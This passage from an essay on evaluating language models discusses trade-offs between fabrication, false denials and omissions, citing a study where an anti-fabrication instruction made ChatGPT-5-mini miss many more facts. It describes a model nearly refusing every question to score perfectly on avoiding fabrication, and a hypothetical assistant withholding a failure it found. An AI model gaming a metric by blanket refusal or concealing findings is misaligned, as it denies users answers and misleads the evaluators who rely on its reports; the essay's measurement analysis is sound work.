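A test that penalizes only one kind of error gives developers a reason to reduce that error even if another kind increases. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili showed in January 2026 how this can happen, although they changed the models' instructions rather than the scoring.

They gave four models the same quizzes about facts planted in Balzac's novels, with and without an instruction against making things up. Some questions asked about information that was not in the text, to see whether the models would invent an answer. These are the scores at each model's longest input, in percent, without and then with the instruction:

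| Model | Facts reported correctly | Inferences drawn correctly | Fabrication avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 87 |

For ChatGPT-5-mini, the fabrication rate fell from 27% to 10%, while the share of facts it failed to report correctly rose from 11% to 28%. A developer whose test counted only fabrications would add the instruction and report a 17-point improvement.

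The trade-off was large in only one of the four models, and mainly on long inputs. Averaged over all lengths, ChatGPT-5-mini lost 6 points on reporting facts and gained 16 on avoiding fabrication, which many operators would accept. DeepSeek lost less than one point on reporting facts and gained 4.5 on avoiding fabrication. An instruction against fabrication therefore doesn't always make a model miss many more facts, but an evaluator who measures only fabrication can't tell whether it has.

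The wording of the instruction may have added to the errors. It told models to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was neither stated nor implied. When the fact is in the text, that reply is a false denial, which is a different kind of false statement from the one the instruction was meant to prevent. The models had no approved way to say that they couldn't find the answer, and it is unclear how many of the new errors would have been abstentions if that option had existed.

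Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model could score 100% on avoiding fabrication by refusing every question. ChatGPT-5-mini came close to doing this in a separate test, where the planted facts clustered around the middle of its longest input. With the instruction, its score for reporting facts fell from 60% to zero, and its score for avoiding fabrication rose from 80% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single quiz, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little.

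### One combined score or separate columns

Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh its errors against each other, even if nobody writes the weights down. A combined score makes those weights explicit, and the evaluator can set them before seeing the results. It also removes the incentive to turn false denials into silent omissions, because at t = 0.75 it deducts 3 points for either.

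Kalai and colleagues give a practical reason to put the penalty in the main score. Separate tests for hallucination already exist, but the far more numerous benchmarks that reward guessing outweigh them. The 2026 version of their paper reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on one set of factual questions, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. If a developer publishes accuracy as the headline figure and errors in a separate column, most readers will probably look at the accuracy.

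But very different models can get the same combined score. A second model that answered correctly 30 times and abstained 170 times would also score 0.15 at t = 0.75. It would never approve the faulty batch but would be of little use. The tie depends on the penalty. At t = 0.5, the original assistant leads by 0.55 to 0.15, and at t = 0.9 it trails by −1.05 to 0.15.

An average can completely hide a trade-off. At its longest input, ChatGPT-5-mini's average score for reporting facts and avoiding fabrication was 81% both with and without the instruction.

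A combined score is least suitable for judging honesty. Suppose a new version of the assistant withheld the failure in 20 runs and had no silent omissions, with everything else unchanged. It would still make 40 errors and score 0.15, although it had gone from being mostly careless to concealing what it found. Separate columns would show the change and help the developer choose a remedy, since better retrieval won't fix withholding. People who assess medical summaries often score such errors separately. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* lists hallucination and omission as separate criteria in human reviewers' rubrics.

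Separate columns can mislead too. The columns list 10% for false denials, 7.5% for silent omissions and 2.5% for withholding, but none shows that, in total, one employee in five got approval for a faulty batch without a warning. A developer can also advertise only the lowest figure.

Whether a reply counts as withholding or as a silent omission depends on how much of the model's reasoning the evaluator can see. If she could see none of it, she would classify the five replies counted as withholding as silent omissions. The withholding rate would fall from 2.5% to zero even though the model hadn't changed, and the combined score would stay the same. A column for withholding therefore needs a note on how much of the reasoning she could read.

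She can avoid some of these problems by publishing the counts (150, 20, 15, 10 and 5) alongside whichever score she chooses, with a note that the line was missing from the window in 8 of the 15 silent omissions. A reader who thinks the penalty for approving a faulty batch should be 9 points instead of 3 can then recalculate the score.
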